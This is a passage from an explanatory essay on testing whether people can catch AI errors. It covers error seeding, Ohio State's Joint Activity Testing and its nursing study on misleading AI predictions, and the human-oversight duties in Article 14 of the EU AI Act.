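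Suspicion affects a comparison between two displays less, provided that both groups are equally suspicious. The tester can also hide a few errors in weeks of normal work, after telling staff that this will happen but not when. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards notifies the screener that the weapon wasn't real.

Permanent seeding changes the screeners' job as well as measuring their performance, because they see far more weapons than passengers carry. This may keep them alert. If so, the measured detection rate holds only while the seeding continues, which seems a good reason to continue it.

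### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University study how people's judgement changes as a machine's advice gets worse. In their method, Joint Activity Testing, people work through cases of increasing difficulty, with and without the machine. The machine does well on some cases, is mediocre on others and fails on some. The researchers plot the joint performance of people and machine against the difficulty of the case. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the purpose is to anticipate how people and machine will cope with untested situations. A steep drop in the curve suggests that their joint performance may collapse when conditions get slightly worse.

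Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the researchers' largest study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases. They always saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers counted higher concern for emergency patients and lower concern for the others as better performance.

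Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. An improvement of 60% would widen that gap to 4.8 points, and a fall of 100% would close it. After a fall of 120%, the nurses would be slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

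An average would hide this. If the AI system gave its best advice (a +60% effect) in 90% of cases and its worst (−108%) in the other 10%, the average would be a 43% improvement. A hospital that saw only that figure would probably buy the system, and in one case in ten its nurses would be unable to pick out emergencies.

The researchers report that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, even though they could see the data that contradicted them. This included routine cases that nurses handled easily without AI. Adding the AI notes to a prediction made little difference. Rayo said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had. The researchers attribute the missed errors to a change in how people thought about the patient, not to laziness or a decision to leave the judgement to the machine.

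They conclude that developers can't make such a system safe just by patching the failures found in testing, because no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. Evaluations should concentrate on helping professionals recognise and recover from AI mistakes. The results support the focus on recognition well. They provide less evidence about recovery, such as how quickly a nurse would act once a patient began to deteriorate, because the study measured ratings of concern. Nearly all the participants were students, and none had a ward of other patients to look after. Experience may not help much, though, since AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from a machine's mistakes.

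The method's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They are also building software to make it easier, so they have an interest in its success. Still, any hospital could adopt the method's central idea by reporting results for good and bad advice separately.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and oversight measures must be suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

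The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

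These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

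A Romanian hospital has used an AI early-warning system since September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*. The system scores patients continuously and alerts nurses, much like the tool in the Ohio State study. It is a certified medical device, and a new product of this kind would have to comply from August 2028.

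Article 14 covers noticing, recognising and correcting a machine's errors, but it sets no minimum detection rate, maximum correction time or limit on false alarms. It doesn't require providers to insert errors and count how many of them people catch, or require the machine to monitor the person. Gaube and colleagues note that compliance criteria are hard to put into practice, and warn that oversight can become symbolic, leaving a person responsible for harm they can't prevent.

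The Act's lack of a minimum detection rate is defensible, because no single rate would suit both a recruitment tool and a heart monitor. But a law could require providers to publish their test results without setting a pass mark. Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they define in advance. One of those measures could be the share of seeded errors that users correct in time. A hospital choosing between two early-warning systems could already ask for that figure.
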